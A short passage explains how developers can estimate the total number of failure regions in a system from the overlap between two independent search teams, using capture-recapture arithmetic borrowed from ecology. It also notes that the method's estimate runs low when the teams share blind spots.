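The developers can get some evidence about D by having two teams search the same version separately. Suppose one team finds 40 failure regions and the other finds 50, with 10 in common. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's regions. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 50 are a quarter of the total, so there are about 200 regions, of which the two teams have found 80. If the teams had 38 regions in common instead, the estimated total would be about 53, of which they would have found 52.

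Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that all regions are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. If both teams start from the same recordings and neither thinks of people carrying boards, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.
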